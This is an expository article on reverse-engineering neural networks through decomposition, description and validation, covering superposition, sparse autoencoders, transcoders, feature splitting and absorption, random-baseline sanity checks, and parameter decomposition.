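# Reverse-engineering neural networks in three stages: decomposition, description and validation, and how each can fail

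## The three stages and the concepts they rest on

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out, from the numbers inside a trained network, what procedure turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers usually break the network into parts (decomposition), state what each part responds to and does (description), and then test whether those statements predict what the network does (validation). This work is needed because nobody designs the procedure. Engineers choose the network's structure and training data, but an automatic process sets the numbers, and even they typically do not know how the finished system performs its task.

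Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) says he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. People now use the term loosely, sometimes for any research on the inside of a model and sometimes for all interpretability research. Reverse engineering fits the narrowest sense the paper lists, which requires a claim that particular internal steps cause a particular output.

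### What a trained network consists of

A network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are numbers that it computes anew for each input. It computes them in layers, each of which multiplies the activations of earlier layers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A neuron is one position in a layer, and its activation is a single number that is large for some inputs and near zero for others.

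Most language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a form that suits reverse engineering. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total for each token to which every later layer adds its output. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the total into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

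In between, two kinds of layer alternate. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) contain neurons and work on each token separately. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For token $i$, a head computes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The weight matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. The heads of a layer work in parallel and add their results to the stream, so a researcher can study them one at a time.

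The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to one. Elhage and colleagues expect this to make the stream unusually hard to interpret.

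### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

A researcher with access to the model can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any experiment with identical results, and change any number mid-computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of an animal's body. That biologist could still fail to understand the animal. Knowing the full implementation (which numbers the computer multiplies) is not enough to know the algorithm (what procedure the multiplications carry out).

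Elhage and colleagues consider the trivial case of a transformer with no layers, only an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The whole model is the product $W_U W_E$. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is approximate a table of which tokens tend to follow which, with "Obama" likely after "Barack". Multiplying the two matrices gives a table that anyone can read. No such table is available for a model that has layers with non-linear steps between them.

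In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah explained the difficulty by comparing a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so it makes sense only to someone who understands both activations. Watching the network on every possible input is impractical, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Programmers who reverse-engineer a binary avoid this problem by dividing its memory into variables that they can understand separately. Olah concluded that activations need to be divided in the same way.

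### What goes into each stage and what comes out

Decomposition takes a trained network, usually with a large sample of inputs, and produces a set of unlabeled components. A component may be a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the space of activations or a vector in the space of weights. Description takes these components and evidence about when each is active and what it affects, and produces hypotheses in human language. Validation derives predictions from the hypotheses and compares them with what the network does.

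Neuron 4b:409 in the image classifier InceptionV1, an example from Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, shows how this works in practice. The decomposition here is into neurons, the units that the network's architecture provides. The pictures that activate this neuron suggest the description "dog head detector". But the same pictures would also activate a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector for some fur texture that only heads have. To choose between these descriptions, Olah's group used feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. The resulting image combined snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head.

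That is good evidence of what activates the neuron, but little evidence of what the rest of the network does with the activation. To learn that, researchers intervene, most often by ablation, which means removing all or part of a component's contribution and seeing what changes. Olah reported an ablation of another part of InceptionV1, a detector for heads and necks that face right. Without it, the network misclassified animals facing right. As a harder test, the group used their understanding of the early layers to write a small program that produced curve detectors by filling in hand-designed weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers.

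When a prediction fails, the researcher returns to an earlier stage. The description may be wrong, and another may fit the same component better. If every short description fails, the components themselves are more likely to be the problem, and the network probably needs a different decomposition. The researcher cannot tell which is the case from the failed prediction alone.

### How decomposition became a stage of its own

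In the 2020 talk, the programme had two steps, "Correctly understand all the neurons" and then "Understand the weights connecting them." The accompanying article, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom in*, based the programme on three claims: that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Olah also asked how researchers could know they were not fooling themselves, so validation was already present in substance. The programme took neurons as the parts, and that choice was barely in question.

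Neurons were only partly suitable. Olah's group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Some of the others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated kinds of input. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose in small networks with synthetic data. When a network had two dimensions and five features were often present, it represented only the two most important features. When each feature was rare, it could represent more of them. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, and a non-linear step can filter out much of the interference.

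If networks do this, features cannot match neurons one to one, and researchers have to decide what parts to divide a network into. Lee Sharkey made that decision the first step of a research agenda in 2024. The agenda's three steps were mathematical description (dividing the network into unlabelled mathematical objects), semantic description (saying what each object does) and validation. He wanted both kinds of description to be accurate and short. A printout of all the weights is perfectly accurate but far too long. A catalogue of polysemantic neurons is not much better, because each entry has to list unrelated meanings. In January 2025 Sharkey and many co-authors gave the steps their present names of decomposition, description and validation, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) already calls this the standard view of reverse engineering.

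So Olah's starting assumption became a stage. The connections between parts also became less prominent, since they made up half of the 2020 programme but have no stage of their own in the later one.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, divides the field's history into waves that differ mainly in the parts into which researchers divide networks. Neurons dominated from about 2012 to 2021. Sparse dictionaries, which re-express activations as combinations of a few learned directions, took over from 2022, and he suggests that components of the weights may come next. He also thinks the field took most of its ideas from neuroscience, though he grants this framing is subjective. Hubel and Wiesel were looking for the stimuli that excite single neurons in 1959, and ablation resembles experiments that burn or cool brain tissue. Neuroscientists had also encountered polysemantic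 neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998.

### Starting from a concept instead

Concept-based interpretability works in the opposite direction from reverse engineering, which starts with a component and tries to find its role. Researchers instead start with a role they have in mind and look for whatever in the network fills it. Their usual tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts the chosen concept from a network's activations. For example, to find out whether a language model tracks grammatical number, a researcher records its activations on sentences with singular and plural subjects, then trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this practice in language research back to 2016, well before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability.

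Probing starts with a concept that somebody cares about, so nobody has to invent a label for a component afterwards. It also has well-documented weaknesses. Many early probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, which suggests that the probes were learning the task themselves. A successful probe shows that activations correlate with the concept, but the network may not use that information. If the examples with plural subjects are also longer sentences, a probe for plural subjects may have found sentence length instead. Probes also can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to start from the components.

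The two traditions overlap in practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that mechanistic researchers also use linear probes, and that many of the old criticisms of probing, including the lack of causal grounding, apply to sparse dictionaries too.

### Features and circuits

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents internally, but there is no generally accepted precise definition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the notion "central yet elusive", and Sharkey suspects that many of the field's conceptual problems result from the lack of a precise definition.

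In his 2022 note, Olah considered several definitions of a feature. One is a property that people can articulate and that the network encodes as a direction in activation space, but this excludes anything for which humans lack a concept. Another counts every function of the input as a feature, but then "car or cat" qualifies as much as "car", and the definition no longer separates meaningful units from arbitrary mixtures. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation divides, or as the things that a network would ideally give a neuron each if it had enough neurons. He admitted that both definitions are vaguer. It helps to distinguish features from components, which are the parts that a decomposition produces. The researcher hopes that each component corresponds to a feature.

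A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, it should come close to the full model's performance on a narrow task. Their example is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads locate an earlier "A" and others pick up the token that came after it. Some researchers would not consider this explanation complete without the whole causal path from input to output, including how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

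### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers commonly use two measures of how closely a circuit matches a full language model. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the actual next token across a body of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. KL divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ departs from another, $P$, and is zero only when the two are identical. In interpretability work, $P$ is typically the output of the original network, and $Q$ is the output of a version that a researcher has altered or rebuilt from an explanation.

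When applied to final outputs, both measures test what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the explanation and the network give the same answers. An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong about how the network works. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one gives the same output as a program that computes 100 × 101 / 2, but neither describes how the other works. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation $E$ as explanatorily faithful to a model $M$ over a distribution of inputs $D$ to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ that $E$ gives for each layer $i$ closely match the model's own activations $x_i$ on inputs from $D$.

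"To the extent that" makes this a matter of degree, and "over $D$" limits it to particular inputs. An explanation may hold on ordinary text but fail on computer code. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues (2023) argue that the right measure depends on the purpose. They note that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs, while a rough one is enough for others.

### What the later stages inherit from decomposition

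Description and validation can cover only the components that decomposition has supplied, because each description is of some component and each ablation removes one. Suppose a researcher who works with neurons finds one that responds to cars and cats. That description is correct, and an ablation might well confirm it by making the network worse at recognising both. But in 2020 Olah raised the possibility that some features go unseen because each is only a small part of many neurons. A researcher could describe every neuron accurately without mentioning such a feature, and testing those descriptions would not reveal that it was missing. Gauderis and colleagues extend the worry to how parts combine. They argue that if the decomposition is wrong, even perfect descriptions of the parts will not combine into an explanation of the whole.

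## Decomposing activations: neurons, attention heads and sparse dictionaries

The simplest way to divide a network is to use the parts its architecture supplies: neurons, attention heads and layers. These parts have exact boundaries, and a researcher can read or change each one without training anything else. But many of them have no single role. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

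*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both. The second condition excludes a neuron that fires on Korean text if nothing later in the network uses that signal.

Attention heads are no better than neurons as units of decomposition. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that heads are also polysemantic, and that the pattern of which token attends to which can mislead. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations may span several layers, so dividing the network by layer could split them.

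Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

### The case for keeping neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the neurons with the highest scores as a circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. They measured the result as

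$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb, $C$ is the circuit running alone, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the model's whole preference for the right verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits built from sparse dictionary features needed to be about the same size.

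Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because of where researchers measured them. An MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, then mixes the neurons through a final weight matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier work used the mixed output as its "neuron" baseline. Measuring neurons before the mixing produced circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

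The same team asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

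A few hundred neurons can control a narrow behaviour without each having a single meaning. The description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and a neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result is most useful as a baseline, because researchers working on circuits had seldom checked in recent work whether a learned dictionary does better than the network's own neurons.

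### Why PCA and SVD find too few directions

If single neurons are the wrong units, combinations of neurons, which are directions in activation space, may be better ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way of finding such directions. A researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, subtracts their mean and arranges them as the columns of a matrix $H$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors the matrix as $H = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, ordered by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for.

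PCA and SVD find directions that are orthogonal to one another, and a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ such directions. If a network represents more than $d$ features, these methods cannot find them all, however much data is available.

PCA can also find the wrong directions. Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, as arrows 120 degrees apart, and the features are equally common but never occur together. PCA returns two perpendicular axes. The activations vary equally in every direction, so the choice of axes is arbitrary, and at least two of the three features will not lie on either axis. In recent benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering models.

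Sparse dictionary learning does not require feature directions to be orthogonal. It assumes that an activation $x$ is approximately a sum $\sum_j a_j f_j$ over a large set of feature directions $f_j$, with most of the coefficients $a_j$ equal to zero. When there are more directions than dimensions, many sums give the same $x$, and the method is designed to find one with few terms.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

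A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study, which stays unchanged. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well $x$ matches one pattern. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how strong the match must be, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zero, so a latent with a weak match is off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents that are on:

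$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The vector $d_j$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix, is the direction that latent $j$ adds. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Counting the active latents (a quantity called L0) would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays constant under almost any small adjustment, so it gives training nothing to follow.

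Researchers usually fix every $d_j$ at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every $z_j$ and double every $d_j$, which would halve the penalty without making the reconstruction any sparser.

After training, a researcher keeps the dictionary of directions $d_j$ and the encoder that determines when each latent is active. Together they turn any activation into a short list of active latents and their strengths. No latent accounts for the remainder, $x - \hat{x}$.

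Typical dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 500 million tokens of text. The residual stream there has 2,304 dimensions, and each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with between 80 and 320 active on a typical token.

In early work, Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human evaluator rated the latents much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

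The basic method's sparsity penalty, though, makes the SAE understate the strength of every feature it finds, an effect known as shrinkage. If a latent has the right direction and its true strength is $a$, the loss for a latent value $z$ is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Several later designs avoid shrinkage. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is on separately from how strong it is. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged. Top-k SAEs keep the $k$ largest values and need no penalty. Batch Top-k SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

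Training can also waste much of the dictionary. Barez and colleagues write that 10–50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE may be dead, meaning they almost never activate. Researchers can restart these latents from examples that the SAE reconstructs badly.

All these designs depend on the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept corresponds to a direction, distance along that direction corresponds to the concept's strength, and concepts combine by addition. Sharkey and colleagues consider the hypothesis well supported for some concepts but false as a claim about all concepts. Even where it holds, a list of directions leaves out how they are arranged relative to one another, and that arrangement also seems to carry meaning.

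### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE rebuilds one set of activations from itself. A transcoder has the same two halves but a different target. It reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

A latent's encoder row gives the pattern that activates it, and its decoder column gives what it adds to the output. The latents therefore form a sparse substitute for the MLP layer, whereas an SAE only helps interpret the layer's output.

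A crosscoder learns a single set of latents for several layers. It sums encoder outputs from all the layers to compute the latents, then reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder. If a feature stays in the residual stream for ten layers, ten separate SAEs may each learn a latent for it, but a crosscoder needs only one. Researchers also train crosscoders on the activations of two models to find features the models share.

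Cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas. A latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell'$ is the sum of the contributions from all layers up to it:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{out}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{\ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell$$

This makes circuits shorter, because one latent can influence a distant layer directly without a copy in every layer between. It also takes a lot of compute, because a network with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders. A 26-layer model such as Gemma-2-2B needs 351 decoders. For the larger Gemma-2-9B, Barez and colleagues put training at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

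### Reconstruction error

The most direct way to measure what a dictionary misses is to replace the real activations with its reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Substituting the reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, Sharkey and colleagues report a 10% loss of performance with SAEs trained on text from the task, and 40% with SAEs trained on general text.

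Those figures date from 2024, and reconstruction has since improved. Gated and Batch Top-k SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than the designs they modified, given the same number of active latents, and JumpReLU SAEs have some of the best reported results. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B activations, and it accounted for 85% of their variance with 160 latents active. This result can't be compared with the GPT-4 one, because the missing 15% could affect the model's predictions a great deal or hardly at all. Barez and colleagues add that better reconstruction does not reliably make SAEs more useful in practice.

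Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error further, but in the extreme case they assign a latent to every data point, which explains nothing. Researchers who study circuits usually avoid the problem by adding the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of circuits in Gemma-2-2B and other models, does this.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes each activation as $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $e$ is the error on the original input, which the researchers hold fixed while they intervene on the latents. Before any intervention, the modified model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Any dictionary, however poor, would produce this match, so it is no evidence that the latents capture what matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a linear function of the original activation predicted much of the error, so the error is not just random noise. This suggests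 that SAEs systematically miss some kinds of structure. Errors also accumulate when researchers replace many layers at once.

### Feature splitting

A feature that has one latent in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the task of identifying a word's first letter, because the answers are easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found two latents for words beginning with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

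To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. They counted a split when adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Real splits typically raised it by 0.05 to 0.1. Sparser SAEs split features more often.

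Researchers disagree about whether this splitting is a failure. Both L latents are easy to understand, and Anthropic treats dictionary size as a setting that controls how finely the dictionary divides features. Splitting is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped to count a model's features or list them definitively. It can also replace a useful concept with trivial ones. A latent for "bank" might split into latents for river banks and investment banks, or into detectors for particular spellings of the word.

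### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. The sparsity penalty causes it when one feature implies another. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $c$ present only when $p$ is. For example, $p$ could be "starts with S" and $c$ could be "short". When both are present, the activation is $p + c$. Two latents, one along each direction, reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, a total of 2. A single latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty therefore favours a "$p$" latent that is inactive when $c$ is present.

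If $c$ also occurred without $p$, the combined latent would be wrong in those cases, and the dictionary would need another latent to correct it. No such correction is needed when $p$ always accompanies $c$.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features appear only alongside the common one. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the common feature. This lowers the pair's average total activation from 0.30 to about 0.27, a small reduction but enough to change what the SAE learns.

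They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

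Someone who looked only at the strongest examples for the "starts with S" latent would have no reason to doubt its label. Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The team's measure probably understates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent replaces it.

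Penalising the number of active latents doesn't remove the pressure to merge. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, considered a family of related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear within fruit. Suppose $k$ of them are active, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount $\alpha$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper once

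$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of this value in all 30 settings tested. Here the specific concepts disappear into the general one, whereas in the "short" example the general concept has gaps.

Features that do not imply each other can also merge. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". To address this, it trains dictionaries with an explicit hierarchy, so that general and specific latents can be active together.

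### Dependence on data, seed and dictionary size

The way a researcher trains a dictionary greatly affects what it contains, whereas training would probably matter little if the dictionary contained the network's own units. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs for chat models that had no good latent for refusing harmful requests when researchers trained the SAEs on general text, but did have one when the training data included chats. The chat models could refuse in both cases, but representing refusal would have done little to reduce the SAE's training loss on general text.

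An SAE's results also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Research reviewed by Barez and colleagues found that, with the same design and data, often fewer than half of the latents are the same across seeds. Common and clear-cut features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. One likely reason is that the problem has no unique solution. When many directions in a dictionary are close to one another, different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, so reconstruction quality can't be used to choose between them.

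Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary gets closer to a complete list of basic units. They first inserted latents from a large SAE into a small one, a method called stitching. Some could replace latents that the small SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the large one's decoder directions and found that many of the large SAE's latents broke down into combinations of simpler directions. Chanin and colleagues mention the example of a latent for Einstein, which broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

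Small dictionaries therefore miss some features, and large ones include features that combine simpler ones, so no size gives a complete list of basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task, or looking for basic units with other methods.

### Comparison with random baselines

SAEs can score well on the usual tests without finding the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues first checked this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, Top-k, recovered 99.9%.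 When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

For real activations there is no answer key, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not learn freely. One version had a decoder with fixed random directions. Another had fixed random encoder directions. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, could adjust its decoder directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The limited versions came close to the ordinary SAEs on standard tests:

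| Test | Limited SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. They accounted for only about 60% of the variance, and with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

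Even so, random directions do surprisingly well. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not as a judgment of SAEs, and they did not run the comparison on transcoders. *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applies SAEs to networks that were never trained. These networks have learned nothing, so any interpretable latents in them must result from patterns in the text or from the architecture.

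### Decomposing the results of a computation

A more basic objection is that even a perfect dictionary would describe only activations, which are the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms. The mechanisms are in the weights and the non-linear functions. Sharkey and colleagues, citing Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), argue that the field has concentrated on the structure of activations and paid little attention to how the weights compute it. An SAE might show that a "Dallas" feature is active in one layer and a "Texas" feature in a later one, but a researcher would need further work to learn how the network gets from the first to the second.

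Transcoders partly meet this objection, because they model the step from a layer's input to its output. They also make some connections readable from the weights alone, without running the network on any input. If an earlier latent writes the direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, and a later latent reads the stream with the encoder row $e_j$, the product $e_j \cdot d_i$ gives the strength of the direct connection between them, ignoring the rescaling the network applies between layers.

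But these are the transcoder's weights, not the network's. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP layer's outputs, and it could compute them differently from the layer, especially on inputs unlike its training data. Transcoders for MLP layers also leave attention unexplained. When researchers use cross-layer transcoders to trace a circuit, they usually record the attention pattern from the original model and hold it fixed, so the circuit shows what happens given that pattern but not why the model attended to those tokens. Parameter decomposition addresses the first problem by dividing the network's own weights.

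## Decomposing parameters, and training networks that come apart more easily

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for mechanisms in a network's weights, because training stores what the network learns there. They treat all the weights as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of simpler vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but they still form a single vector. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses this fact, while removing the vector should make no difference on other inputs.

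Decomposing the network's own weights also avoids a risk with transcoders, which may compute a layer's output differently from the layer itself. Any sum of parameter components is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

### Four requirements for the components

There are endless ways to split a set of weights, and most of them explain nothing. Even the simplest matrix has many:

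$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits are exact. But if the matrix only receives one non-zero input at a time, the first split uses only one piece for each input, while the second always uses both. The first is therefore better for studying the pieces separately.

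Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for a good decomposition:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- On any one input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded ones, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the simplicity requirement, a researcher could call the whole network one component. The requirement that any combination of unneeded components be removable exposes components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would make both look unneeded. Removing either one alone shows that the network depends on each. The same requirement rules out decompositions that only memorise the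 training data.

### From gradient attributions to learned importances

The earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. For each input, Braun and colleagues estimated how much each component contributed to the output, kept the components with the highest estimates and ran the network using only their sum as its weights. Training then adjusted the components until this reduced network gave the same output as the original. Two other loss terms pushed the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank, meaning that each reads from and writes to only a few directions.

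APD recovered, with small errors, the already known mechanisms of three toy networks. One network stored features in superposition, one computed more non-linear functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers.

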